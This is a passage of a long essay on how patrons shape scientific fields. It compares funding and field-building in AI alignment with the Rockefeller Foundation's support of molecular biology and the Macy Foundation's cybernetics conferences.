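One of the clearest statements of the problem comes from a patron, the Rockefeller Foundation. In December 1933 its trustees set up a committee to appraise the foundation's work. The Depression had cut the yield on its securities from 6.59% in 1929 to 4.21%, and one trustee wanted to spend much of the money on studying crime instead. According to Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), the trustees were also uneasy about letting administrators intervene in academic science.

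Raymond Fosdick, the committee's chairman, wrote the report, published in December 1934. He said that if a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, plenty of institutions "will develop a zeal for the prosecution of these studies". A foundation's money gave it "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour", and even well-meaning trustees could choose badly.

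Fosdick made this criticism as a trustee writing for other trustees, not as a disappointed applicant. But the report's main safeguards were good judgement and "eternal vigilance", and Kohler finds that in practice the report strengthened the officers' power to guide research. In the 1920s the foundation had avoided appearing to dictate to scientists by giving universities large capital grants and letting committees of the National Research Council choose its fellows. Henry Dakin, a chemist the committee consulted, wanted "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism".

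Fosdick's remark covers only why researchers enter a field. A chemist who takes up biology for the money may come to care about it, and may discover something that convinces biologists who never had a grant. The remark is good evidence that patrons can create interest in a subject, but it doesn't show that the interest stays shallow.

### Looking like a research organization

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how agreement might stay shallow. They describe how people share ideas about what a proper school, hospital or business contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. An organization that adopts these features gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not the features are useful. One of their examples is an econometric analysis that perhaps nobody reads or believes. It still reassures investors, and if a plan fails, managers can point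 to the analysis as evidence that they were careful.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations let their formal structure and daily work diverge, and rely on trust because close inspection could expose the gap. This is easiest where the product is hard to judge. For example, it is much harder to prove that a high-school graduate is defective than a car. Meyer and Rowan also count research and development among the activities whose outputs are hard to appraise. In such cases, people fall back on outside signs of worth, such as prizes and endorsements from important people.

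By this reasoning, growth can hide a lack of agreement more easily in some parts of alignment than in others. If someone publishes a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), other people can attack it the same day. But nobody can yet inspect the product of a research agenda for systems that don't exist. An institute working on such an agenda can have fellows, advisers and a well-designed website long before anyone can tell whether its work is any good.

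This extends their argument from organizations to scientific fields. The 1977 article is also mainly theory with illustrations, not a test. And a gap between structure and work doesn't mean the work is bad, since children do learn things in schools that nobody inspects closely.

### Criticism from outside the field

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the most detailed outside study of AI safety's culture. Ahmed, who studies technology and society, began the work in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was putting large sums into the field. Ahmed recalled wondering what the money would do for a community that was already tight-knit and well placed to have influence, in an interview with Hendrix published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024).

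Ahmed explained on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the researchers started with the people the fund supported and with 80,000 Hours, a careers site with a large job board. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field. According to an abstract from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, the researchers analysed career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these practices hold together a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

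Ahmed's account fits the critics' story about recruits fairly well. Newcomers tend to read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They find jobs through the same site and post research without formal review on forums where other members quickly build on it. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

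A study like this can show how ideas and people move through a community, but it can't show that the ideas are wrong, and it isn't meant to set a standard for research quality, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out. It also doesn't compare AI safety with other fields. Economists and physicists have their own jargon, standard books and informal networks, so it's hard to tell from this study whether AI safety is unusually uniform for a young field.

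Ahmed is also openly critical of the community. The study came out in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed each other's papers. One of the editors told Hendrix that they had wanted a "supportive peer review process". The editors' reason was that criticism of power in AI had trouble getting into computer-science venues, which may well be true. AI safety researchers rely on their own forums for similar reasons, but critics call that insularity.

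Some of Ahmed's own observations suggest that the community is less uniform than it appears. Computer science professors used FTX money to buy time off from teaching and treated it as an ordinary grant, without asking about the project behind it. Other people wore effective altruist merchandise but told Ahmed that they liked the community without agreeing with all the ideas. Neither group seems to have developed much zeal, but a count of grants or of people at an event would include them, which makes the field look larger and more united than it is.

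Another outside criticism is that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff take the phrase from Lazar and Nelson (2023) and attribute it partly to the rationalists, the community around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning. This criticism is compatible with the complaint that the field lacks agreement, because people can share premises, vocabulary and friends without agreeing on what would make AI safe. The people who disagree about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for example, share a culture of careful calculation.

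Defenders can reply that disagreement is normal in a young field, as it was in the study of electricity before Franklin. Alignment researchers also don't hide their disagreements from each other. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more division than an outsider might expect. If growth hides the lack of agreement, it probably does so mostly for people who see only the institutions, such as politicians or new donors.

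### Complaints from inside

People in and around the field make some of the same criticisms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that funders, researchers and company staff often share offices, friendships and even homes in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Alex Altair, an independent researcher hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone familiar than to vet "a random person from the internet". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

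The forums also filter what newcomers can contribute. LessWrong's moderators check every first contribution by hand, and the site gives some users' votes more weight than others', according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*. To join the Alignment Forum, people have to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. These rules probably keep out a lot of bad writing, but they could also keep out good writing that starts from unfamiliar assumptions. The members who would have to notice this were admitted under the same rules.

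Interpretability is the critics' favourite example of a research fashion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, complain that the newcomers rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. Yet some of those researchers have also taken up interpretability. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on language models, explained this dryly in 2024: students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza".

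Shared funding has not stopped these arguments. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, yet it published a long criticism of the community that Coefficient Giving funds. Some groups have also acted on their doubts. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, an organization central to the field, closed one of its core programmes because it feared the programme might be speeding up AI.

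That is evidence against a crude version of the criticism, in which researchers are afraid to disagree with their funder. It is weaker evidence against a subtler version, in which the funder tolerates any amount of argument on forums but keeps paying for the same kinds of work, so the arguments make little difference to what researchers do. Google DeepMind's decision to pull back from some of its interpretability work is better evidence that researchers can abandon a fashionable line of research. But DeepMind pays its own staff, so its decision doesn't show how easily a donor-funded group could do the same.

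### Wentworth's postmortem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth published the best-known insider criticism in December 2024, in the LessWrong essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. Wentworth had more or less given up hope that the field would find a paradigm and then progress much faster. Some common ways of working had emerged, but Wentworth thought they had won because they suited easy problems. The essay compares most of the field to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

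Wentworth explains how this could happen with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Everyone has behaved sensibly, but the field has lost Alice, who understood a hard problem, while Bob may be working on the wrong one.

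This is the same kind of selection as in the example of the 100 researchers, but here the patron only needs to prefer visible results, not a particular theory. Wentworth's explanation would fit the dominance of interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training at the big conferences, since all three produce results quickly. It would also mean that more money makes things worse if funders distribute it the same way. Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who might make progress on the hard problems.

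*Now What?*, another LessWrong post, describes a different way for a field to grow without making progress. A newcomer may reason that recruiting two more people doubles the impact of joining. But if everyone reasons this way, the field fills with recruiters and nobody does the research.

The best reply to Wentworth is that researchers learn from problems they can make progress on, as electricians did from the Leyden jar. RLHF also began as a problem of this kind. Alice may have learned a great deal in those months, but if she had no way to tell a good idea from a bad one, another ten years might not have helped.

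Argument alone probably can't settle this. Wentworth assumes that most current work avoids the hard problems, and says the essay isn't meant to convince people who disagree. The reply also has a gap, because a lack of money can cause a lack of feedback. Campos and Schiff note that at most a few dozen people work on some promising areas, such as infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty. If funders never invest in an area early, they may never find out whether it was promising.

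### Telling imposed uniformity from earned agreement

Applicants who narrowly missed a grant in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals could provide some of the best evidence. If most of them kept working on the same problems with other money, their interest was probably their own. If most went back to their old subjects and vocabulary, their interest looks more like Fosdick's zeal. Some would have dropped the work only because they couldn't afford it, so it would help to ask them whether they still think the problem matters. The funder has the list of applicants, so it would have to run the study or help someone else do it.

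Surveys of current researchers also miss people who left the field, like Alice, who may know the most about why a problem is hard. In the example of the 100 researchers, 89% of those surveyed at the end would be working on the favoured approach, but the original 100 might still be evenly split.

Comparing a group's papers from before and after a grant can also show whether a new vocabulary reflects a change in the research. Someone could remove the introductions and the funder's name, then ask other researchers what problem each paper addresses. If only the introductions changed, the group has adopted little more than the funder's language.

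Timing would also help distinguish earned agreement from imposed uniformity. Earned agreement should follow a result that people who changed their minds can name. Some of those people should have worked on a rival approach and had no grant to gain by switching. Imposed uniformity should follow funding announcements and shift again when the patron's priorities change.

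## Whether Rockefeller money created molecular biology

Molecular biology, the study of living things at the level of large molecules such as proteins and DNA, is field-builders' favourite example of a science that a patron started. The Rockefeller Foundation began funding this kind of work in 1933, and within thirty years biologists had found the structure of DNA and begun to read the genetic code. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, written for donors, credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting" the field. *A report on scientific branch creation*, a post on a forum about scientific progress, says the foundation, and in particular its officer Warren Weaver, "basically created" it.

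Weaver mostly used Rockefeller money to pay people in existing sciences to use new instruments. Molecular biology's institutes and societies came later, after some of its main discoveries, and governments paid for most of the institutes. The field's history is therefore weak evidence that alignment's donors are using a method that has already worked.

### From endowments to projects

The Rockefeller charities' capital grants of the 1920s went mostly to buildings and endowments, leaving little for research itself. One charity, the International Education Board, spent $16 million on the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, but only 1.6% went directly to research. As Kohler explains, American universities grew so fast in that decade that grants like these could no longer influence science as a whole, so the foundation needed a narrower target.

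The Rockefeller Foundation settled on biology partly by accident. Herman Spoehr, the plant physiologist who took over its natural sciences division in 1930, wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. Spoehr left the following year, and the foundation's president, Max Mason, hired an old colleague, Weaver, who had trained in mathematics and physics. Weaver's first plan, from the autumn of 1932, also covered the earth, the atmosphere and quantitative psychology. Mason cut most of these subjects, and the trustees dropped the earth sciences in 1934. Kohler thinks the Depression helped the programme because the shortage of money forced Weaver to give up side interests and keep to one theme.

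The theme was that biologists should use the tools of physics and chemistry. In X-ray crystallography, for example, researchers pass X-rays through a material and work out the arrangement of its molecules from the pattern on a film. William Astbury, a physicist at Leeds, used X-rays to show that wool is elastic because its long, folded protein molecules can stretch out. The ultracentrifuge spins a solution fast enough to separate large molecules by weight. Isotopes, which are heavier or radioactive versions of ordinary atoms, work as labels. At Columbia University, Hans Clarke's biochemists built heavy atoms into food substances, fed them to animals, and looked for the labelled atoms in the animals' tissues.

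Weaver paid for such work with a new kind of grant, usually about $6,700 a year for three years. Each grant went to a specific project, often one shared by physical scientists and biologists, which gave Weaver much more say than an endowment would have. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, including 16 in biochemistry and biophysics and 6 in genetics. With the programme's support, Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge at Uppsala, and Niels Bohr, George de Hevesy and August Krogh used radioactive isotopes to study physiology in Copenhagen. The programme also supported Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds at Caltech and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes govern metabolism, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

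Weaver added up the spending in a review for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958). From 1932 to the end of 1958, the programme committed $88.3 million, including money for agriculture and virus research. Of this, $48.9 million was for experimental biology, nearly half of it as general support for biology. Work combining biology with physics received $3.3 million, and work combining it with chemistry received about $10.7 million. These two categories are the part of the programme that people remember, but together they received less than a third of the money for experimental biology. Weaver warned that someone else might have classified many of the grants differently.

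The Rockefeller Foundation also kept endowing universities. Its *Annual Report 1938* (1938) lists $1.5 million towards an endowment for biology at the University of Chicago, about thirty times what Astbury's project received for the next five years.

The same report introduced the field's name, though the field itself had barely formed. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from a science-policy centre, quotes Weaver's statement that "a new branch of science" called molecular biology was coming into being. He included Astbury's work on proteins, Clarke's work with labelled atoms, and the development of needles fine enough to cut the nucleus out of a single cell. These projects all borrowed methods from physics or chemistry but shared hardly any research problems. That year, the foundation classed only five of fifty small grants for experimental biology as molecular biology.

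### What Weaver promised the trustees

In February 1934, Weaver gave the trustees a much grander account of what the money was for, which was to create a new science of man. He asked whether people could learn to breed "superior men", bring sex under rational control, and treat the mental and physical disorders caused by faulty glands. He also hoped to turn psychology into a tool anyone could use every day, and to learn enough about vital processes to "rationalize human behavior".

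Weaver had reasons to talk like this. Many people blamed physics and chemistry for the industrial collapse, and some wanted a moratorium on research. One trustee doubted that civilization would last long enough to benefit from new knowledge. Weaver also shared his programme with Alan Gregg, whose medical division was building up psychiatry. Kohler thinks this link with psychiatry protected Weaver's basic research when it was most vulnerable.

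The experts the foundation consulted were less hopeful. Simon Flexner, who ran the separate Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, shared Raymond Fosdick's worry that scientists would change subjects to get grants. Flexner also argued that physical and chemical methods were general tools, so a plan to use them was hardly a new programme. David Edsall, a trustee and the dean of Harvard Medical School, expected a "slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" that might become profoundly important in a few decades, but doubted it would quickly solve any very important problem.

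Edsall was about right. By the mid-1930s enthusiasm for hormone treatments was already fading, and in 1937 Fosdick, by then the foundation's president, moved research on glands, sex and nutrition into Gregg's division. Weaver seems to have been relieved, and he asked to put more money into chemistry. Some research on behaviour stayed in his programme, including a chimpanzee colony in Florida that the foundation had supported since 1929. But when the trustees agreed in 1938 to keep funding the colony, the plan was to give more attention to physiology, neurology and biochemistry.

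The programme therefore failed at much of what Weaver had told the trustees it was for, but it produced something they hadn't asked for. That makes it awkward evidence for the view that a patron can plan a science, and a better example of a patron dropping ideas that weren't working. In 1934 and 1935, for instance, the foundation paid for a survey of research on mitogenetic radiation, a faint radiation that living cells supposedly gave off. The survey was a fairly cheap way to look into the idea, which most scientists had abandoned by the end of the decade.

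In 1936, Weaver himself wrote that much of the money had increased the amount of research without changing its quality or direction. He thought a few grantees, including Pauling, Astbury and Bohr's group, had begun to change biology, but that most of this success was still to come.

### What the historians disagree about

Lily Kay argues in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that leading scientists and their sponsors steered molecular biology towards a vision of science and society that they shared.

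Kohler also thinks Weaver mattered a great deal, but his claim is narrower than the field-builders'. He finds that the programme changed several disciplines, above all biochemistry, where a new generation learned to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. Few of the people Weaver funded in that area were biochemists in the usual sense, and the older leaders of American biochemistry got almost nothing. But Kohler says Weaver didn't set out to develop disciplines as such, which doesn't fit well with the idea that he founded one.

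In 1982, the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the usual view that the Rockefeller Foundation was important in founding molecular biology. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular* (García Deister, 2011) describes her argument. In her view, the foundation paid carefully chosen scientists, who were also good administrators, to bring techniques from physics into biology. This "colonization" of biology by physics sped up the study of life at the molecular level. But she argued that the discipline itself emerged in the 1960s under different conditions, since governments had become the main funders of biology during and after the war and had tied research more closely to their own aims. The foundation was one of the steadiest funders from 1930 to 1960, but it doesn't follow that it was important in founding the discipline.

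Four historians published replies in 1984. Robert Olby's discussed Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling. Both worked on the structure of proteins, and the foundation had supported Astbury from 1934, so they are good examples for its defenders. But two successful grantees are better evidence that the money helped them than that it created a discipline. Ditta Bartels asked whether the foundation's policy had succeeded or failed. The answer depends heavily on whether one judges the policy by the aims of 1934 or the results of 1953.

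Edward Yoxen and John Fuerst raised a more serious difficulty for Abir-Am. Yoxen thought the foundation had tried to select problems, methods and experimental systems as well as people, and that this changed what biologists would accept as an explanation. Fuerst argued that physics had supplied many of the new field's problems along with its techniques. If they are right, the foundation helped create some of the agreement that makes a field mature.

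García Deister uses gene regulation to test this. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, published a model of how bacteria switch genes on and off. They used the term "operon" for a group of neighbouring genes controlled by a single switch. Later accounts often treat the operon as the solution to one of the fundamental problems of life that the Rockefeller Foundation had set out to solve.

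Neither Monod nor Jacob had started with gene regulation. Monod was studying how bacteria make the enzymes they need to digest lactose, a sugar. Jacob, who worked on another floor, was studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria. In the late 1950s they realized that the same mechanism might explain both sets of experiments. Gene regulation was also missing from the list of biology's central problems that Pauling and Beadle had sent the foundation in 1945, along with a request for $6 million over fifteen years. The foundation's main contribution in Paris was equipment.

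This is good evidence that the foundation didn't choose one of the field's most important problems. It is only one case, though, and Yoxen could reply that Jacob and Monod were still looking for a molecular mechanism, the kind of explanation the foundation had encouraged.

The word "colonization" may also be too strong. In the foundation's spectroscopy projects at Chicago and Utrecht, which used light to identify substances in cells, the physicists depended on the biologists they worked with. The work at Chicago suffered when no biologist was available.

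The dispute is partly about what counts as creating a field. The foundation has a strong claim to have spread the instruments and trained many of the people who used them. Its claim to have supplied the research problems is weaker, and it did little to set up the journal or the institutes. Abir-Am has pointed out that the field's most honoured scientists have an interest in a simple origin story, and so do the foundation's admirers. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* (2023) concludes that the field had many origins and that nobody planned the merger of sciences that produced it.

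### A small network first, and institutes later

One of these origins was the phage group, an informal network that formed around the physicist Max Delbrück. Its members studied phages, viruses that infect bacteria, because they are simple and multiply quickly. *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) uses the group as a case study of how a research specialty forms. The early network was very small. Its three central figures were Delbrück, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey, and the *Phage group* page on Kris Yotam's wiki names only seven other important members, including James Watson.

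The group grew mainly through a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, where newcomers learned its methods and way of thinking. According to Blue Skies Bench Space, a science-history site, almost every American molecular biologist descends academically from one of the three founders. That may be a slight exaggeration, but it suggests how far a good course can spread a small group's methods. Alignment fellowships are meant to do something similar, but students on the phage course, unlike alignment fellows, could check whether a method worked by infecting a dish of bacteria.

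Other groups were forming around different instruments and organisms. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012) describes a handful of centres after the war, including Caltech, Cambridge, Paris, Brussels and Geneva. The Geneva group, whose history Bruno Strasser has written, formed around an electron microscope. The groups had different skills and equipment, but several could compare results because they worked on the same few organisms, such as the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some of the field's agreement probably came from sharing organisms, since a surprising result in one laboratory was relevant to work in another.

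Most of the formal institutions appeared after the structure of DNA:

| Year | Money and institutions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | The Rockefeller programme begins | |
| 1938 | Weaver uses the name "molecular biology" | |
| 1951 | Weaver plans the foundation's withdrawal | |
| 1953 | | Watson and Francis Crick find the double-helix structure of DNA |
| 1959 | The *Journal of Molecular Biology* begins | |
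| Around 1960 | European governments begin to plan institutes | |
| 1961 | | The operon model; the first "word" of the genetic code |
| 1963 | Biologists agree to set up the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) | |

In 1951, before the discovery of the double helix, Weaver drew up a plan to move the foundation's money from molecular biology to other areas, and agriculture became his main interest. CSPO says that he hadn't wanted federal money to take the foundation's place, but by then it had. The withdrawal was gradual, and some projects in Europe kept their grants for several more years. But molecular biology grew most after its first patron had mostly left, which is hard to explain if the foundation's money was all that sustained the field.

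Governments paid for some of the central work even before they built institutes for it. Watson and Crick worked at Cambridge, where Britain's Medical Research Council had a unit that studied the structure of biological molecules. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the first word of the genetic code at the National Institutes of Health, an American government agency.

By around 1960, according to Rheinberger, government planners had noticed molecular biology. France set up a new research agency after Charles de Gaulle came to power in 1958, and chose Monod and his colleagues to advise its programme in molecular biology. Delbrück took a leading part in Germany's plans. Both governments turned to scientists who already had results, but they also wanted to catch up with the United States, so they didn't found the new institutes purely on the strength of the science.

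On this evidence, the field's institutions followed its discoveries, roughly as Kuhn would have expected. A smaller amount of money and a few informal networks came before both the discoveries and the institutions.

### What might have happened without the grants

Weaver thought nobody could say whether Rockefeller money created molecular biology. He called each research grant "an experiment without a control", because nobody can know what would have happened without it, and he warned that the foundation's money was often only a small part of what a scientist needed. His objection holds for any single grant, but it's still possible to ask which parts of the programme would have been hardest to replace.

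The basic idea of molecular biology would have been the easiest part to develop without Rockefeller money. Kohler notes that reformers in genetics, embryology and the study of hormones were already calling for more chemistry, and that chemists were eager to work on biology. The physical discoveries didn't depend on Weaver either. Harold Urey had discovered heavy hydrogen, and the Joliot-Curies learned to make ordinary elements radioactive in 1934. Somebody would surely have tried using these isotopes to study living things.

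They might have done so only much later, though, because equipment was scarce. The foundation paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. Rheinberger points out that until the late 1950s, many instruments worked only in the few places that had built them, so people had to travel to learn to use them. Fellowships and travel grants made this possible, and fellowships alone took 13.5% of the programme's total spending.

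A grant to the University of Rochester shows how a little money could make a difference. The physicists there had built a cyclotron, a machine that can make atoms radioactive, for their own research, but nobody had money for the extra staff needed to run it at night for the biologists and doctors. In 1938 the foundation gave $35,000 over three years for this purpose. Seven other departments used the radioactive atoms to study such things as how the body absorbs iron and resists disease.

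It is harder to say whether the foundation's fellows would have managed without it. Delbrück left Nazi Germany for Caltech on a Rockefeller fellowship, and the phage group might never have formed if he hadn't. But Luria, another refugee from Europe, came on a Guggenheim fellowship, so at least one other patron might have helped.

Tracing famous discoveries back to the foundation makes its influence look larger than it was. CSPO calls the foundation the main early funder of the Cambridge laboratory where Watson and Crick worked, and Watson had trained in the phage group, so the discovery of the double helix has at least two links to Rockefeller money. But before the war, the foundation was one of the largest supporters of academic science in the United States and had grantees across Europe, so almost any important biological discovery of the 1950s would have had some link to it. A historian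 could find out how much the money mattered by counting how many good projects went ahead after Weaver turned them down.

Molecular biology would probably still have appeared without the grants, perhaps ten years later. Governments were spending heavily on research by the end of the 1940s and would have bought many of the same instruments. The length of the delay is a guess, though, and some of those governments might have been less interested without the work of the 1930s to build on.

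### A patron that declined to build a field

In 1938 Weaver had the chance to build a field, as alignment's donors have done. He described biophysics as "an orphan subject". It had no core of problems and methods, no university departments and no outstanding researchers. Able young physicists were interested but hesitated to enter a profession with so little chance of a permanent job. To change that, a patron would have had to endow chairs, build laboratories, and recruit and train people. The foundation wasn't willing to do this, and Weaver recommended biophysics to another foundation, if it had enough faith and patience.

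He put most of his effort into biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics, which already had clear problems, trained recruits and a record of success. When one of his grantees reported a result with labelled atoms, other biochemists could judge it by existing standards.

Alignment in its early years looked much more like biophysics than biochemistry. Its donors paid for the fellowships, institutes and forums that Weaver's foundation declined to provide, so the success of molecular biology is little evidence of whether their approach will work. The biophysics episode gives some support to Ben-David and Collins, since the lack of jobs was keeping talented people away. But we can't tell from it what would have happened if a patron had created the jobs, or whether the people who took them would have agreed on anything.

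Field-builders tend to argue that both money and institutions can usefully come before agreement. Molecular biology supports the claim about money but gives much less support to the one about institutions, because most of the field's institutions came late. Alignment's defenders would find closer precedents in fields that had chairs or research centres early, such as experimental psychology and bioethics, though the evidence of eventual agreement is weaker there.

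Some alignment funding, such as Open Philanthropy's grants for experiments on language models, is closer to what Weaver did. Donors could go further by paying for computing time or access to the largest models for university researchers who can't afford either. Donors who support agent foundations or entirely new approaches to superintelligence are taking the kind of risk that Weaver avoided with biophysics. The risk may be worth taking, but Weaver's success is not evidence that the research they fund will succeed.

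Weaver's programme gave proteins a central place, yet the field's most famous discovery was about DNA. This emphasis did less harm than it might have, because X-ray crystallography worked on both. Alignment donors could similarly limit the harm of picking the wrong problem by funding tools and skills that would still be useful for other problems.

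## Cybernetics and cognitive science: funded meetings that did not produce one discipline

While molecular biologists were coming to share organisms and instruments, another group of scientists was trying to build a common science mostly through discussion. Their subject was *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Between 1946 and 1953 it had a patron, regular meetings and some of the best-known scientists in the United States, including the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, yet it never became a single discipline. Cognitive science later had similar advantages and a few departments, but it didn't become one either, and many cognitive scientists say nobody should have expected it to.

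### The Macy conferences

The patron was the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, which mainly supported medical research. In May 1942 Frank Fremont-Smith, the head of its medical office, invited a small group to discuss hypnotism and conditioned reflexes. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth excited them with a talk on another subject.

Rosenblueth had been working with Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on *feedback*, in which the result of an action affects what a system does next. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off accordingly. Rosenblueth thought purposeful behaviour in animals might work the same way, in which case scientists could explain it without referring to future events. Mead was so absorbed that she didn't notice she had broken a tooth, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*.

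Two other listeners, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, pressed for more meetings. Fremont-Smith organized ten, and McCulloch chaired them all. About twenty people formed a core group, and more than forty guests also attended, most of them only once. Whitaker (2003) argues in *The Macy Conferences* that members often invited people they knew or people who shared their outlook, which kept the group divided into the same camps. Wiener and von Neumann said that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist attended.

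Each conference lasted two or three days and consisted mainly of conversation. The first five have no published proceedings, so historians rely on notes, memories and McCulloch's summaries. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist, edited the proceedings from the sixth conference onwards, with help from Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber.

The conferences did not take the name "cybernetics" until six of the ten were over. Their earlier titles were long, such as "Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems", and changed several times. In 1949 von Foerster, who was still learning English, found the current title daunting and suggested using that of Wiener's new book, *Cybernetics*.

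Max Delbrück, whose phage group had done so much for molecular biology, went to the fifth Macy conference in 1948. Von Neumann had wanted a geneticist in the group, and the organizers expected Delbrück to join. He never came back, and the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* reports that years later he called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Much of that meeting was about language, so it may have been a bad one for a geneticist to judge the series by. But the Macy group also lacked the kind of shared test that phage researchers had.

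### Sharing words without sharing problems

The group did share some concepts, above all feedback and information, but its members used them for different purposes.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer who attended three of the conferences, had defined information exactly. The average information in a message is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible message. The result of a fair coin toss therefore carries one bit. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the result carries about 0.47 bits on average, because it is easier to guess. The definition ignores what a message means, so news of whether a relative survived an operation also carries one bit if the odds were even.

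At the eighth conference, in March 1951, the British physicist Donald MacKay proposed a broader theory of information that tried to include meaning. This started an argument over whether "information," as the group used the word, included meaning. Other members, such as Wiener and Bateson, used the word differently. Wiener connected information with how organized a system is, while Bateson saw it as part of how people make sense of things. Neither was at the 1951 meeting, and Wiener had stopped coming altogether. Those who wanted to leave meaning out generally prevailed at the conferences, but the other uses survived in fields like family therapy and sociology.

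Both sides could have been right, because they had different problems. Shannon's theory is about how few symbols a message needs and how fast a noisy line can carry it. A telephone company has to deliver the words whatever they mean, and an engineer can test a new code by trying it. Bateson wanted to understand human communication, and in 1952 he told the group that paradox was central to it. No measurement of a telephone line could show whether that was true. Even if everyone had accepted Shannon's definition of information, Bateson would have had the same problem to solve under another name.

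Something similar happened to the term "feedback". In a 1976 interview quoted by the History of Anthropology Review, Mead and Bateson complained that the psychologist Kurt Lewin had taken the term to mean telling a group afterwards what had happened. Lewin's usage is close to what most people now mean by the word, but differs from what Rosenblueth had described.

The group could settle a dispute when its members agreed on how to check the answer. In 1949 von Neumann sent a message arguing that the brain had too few neurons to account for human abilities, so each neuron must be more complicated than McCulloch's model allowed. The physiologists liked this idea, but the debate ended when Walter Pitts, McCulloch's collaborator, showed that von Neumann's calculation was invalid. By contrast, the physiologist Ralph Gerard said in 1946 that the brain was more analogue than digital, and when he made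 essentially the same points in 1950, the group had another long argument. Bateson had to ask what "analogue" and "digital" meant.

After the last conference, McCulloch had to summarize what the group had agreed on. He could report mainly that members had got to know each other slightly better and could now "fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

It may be unfair to call this a failure. Whitaker finds little evidence that the participants were consciously trying to found a discipline. They were mathematicians and psychologists when they arrived and still were when they left. But some of them had hoped for more. Mead recalled in 1968 that they had expected to do "real interdisciplinary research" in a shared language, but "the whole thing fragmented."

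### Support from two governments

The American Society for Cybernetics dates from 1964, eleven years after the last conference. Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, attributes its founding largely to the Cold War. Some people in the Soviet Union thought cybernetics could provide the theory they needed to run a planned economy, and the Soviet government funded it generously. Some American officials then began to worry about a "cybernetics gap". A lunch club in Washington, whose members included people from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and IBM, founded the society. A government grant helped it start a journal.

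Soviet writers attacked cybernetics as a pseudoscience in the early 1950s. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how it won official approval after Stalin's death, and how researchers in economics, linguistics and biology then took up the name. Some geneticists used the name as shelter from the followers of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and still had great power over Soviet biology. These researchers had good reasons to use the name, but the reasons had little to do with sharing a theory.

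The American response is even weaker evidence that the field was maturing, because officials were reacting to Soviet spending and not to any new result. Counting the governments that supported cybernetics would overstate its independent support, since the United States was largely copying the Soviet Union.

The society lost control of its journal after a dispute with the publisher, held no meetings in the late 1970s, and for a few years had a rival in Philadelphia. It usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to concentrate almost entirely on *second-order cybernetics*, which studies observers along with the systems they observe. Membership fell to about a hundred, and the remaining members presumably agreed with each other more, mainly because others had left.

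### The laboratory that lost its patron

Von Foerster had founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, and it became the leading American centre for cybernetics. Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000) lists 25 grants to the laboratory, 15 of them from the US Air Force.

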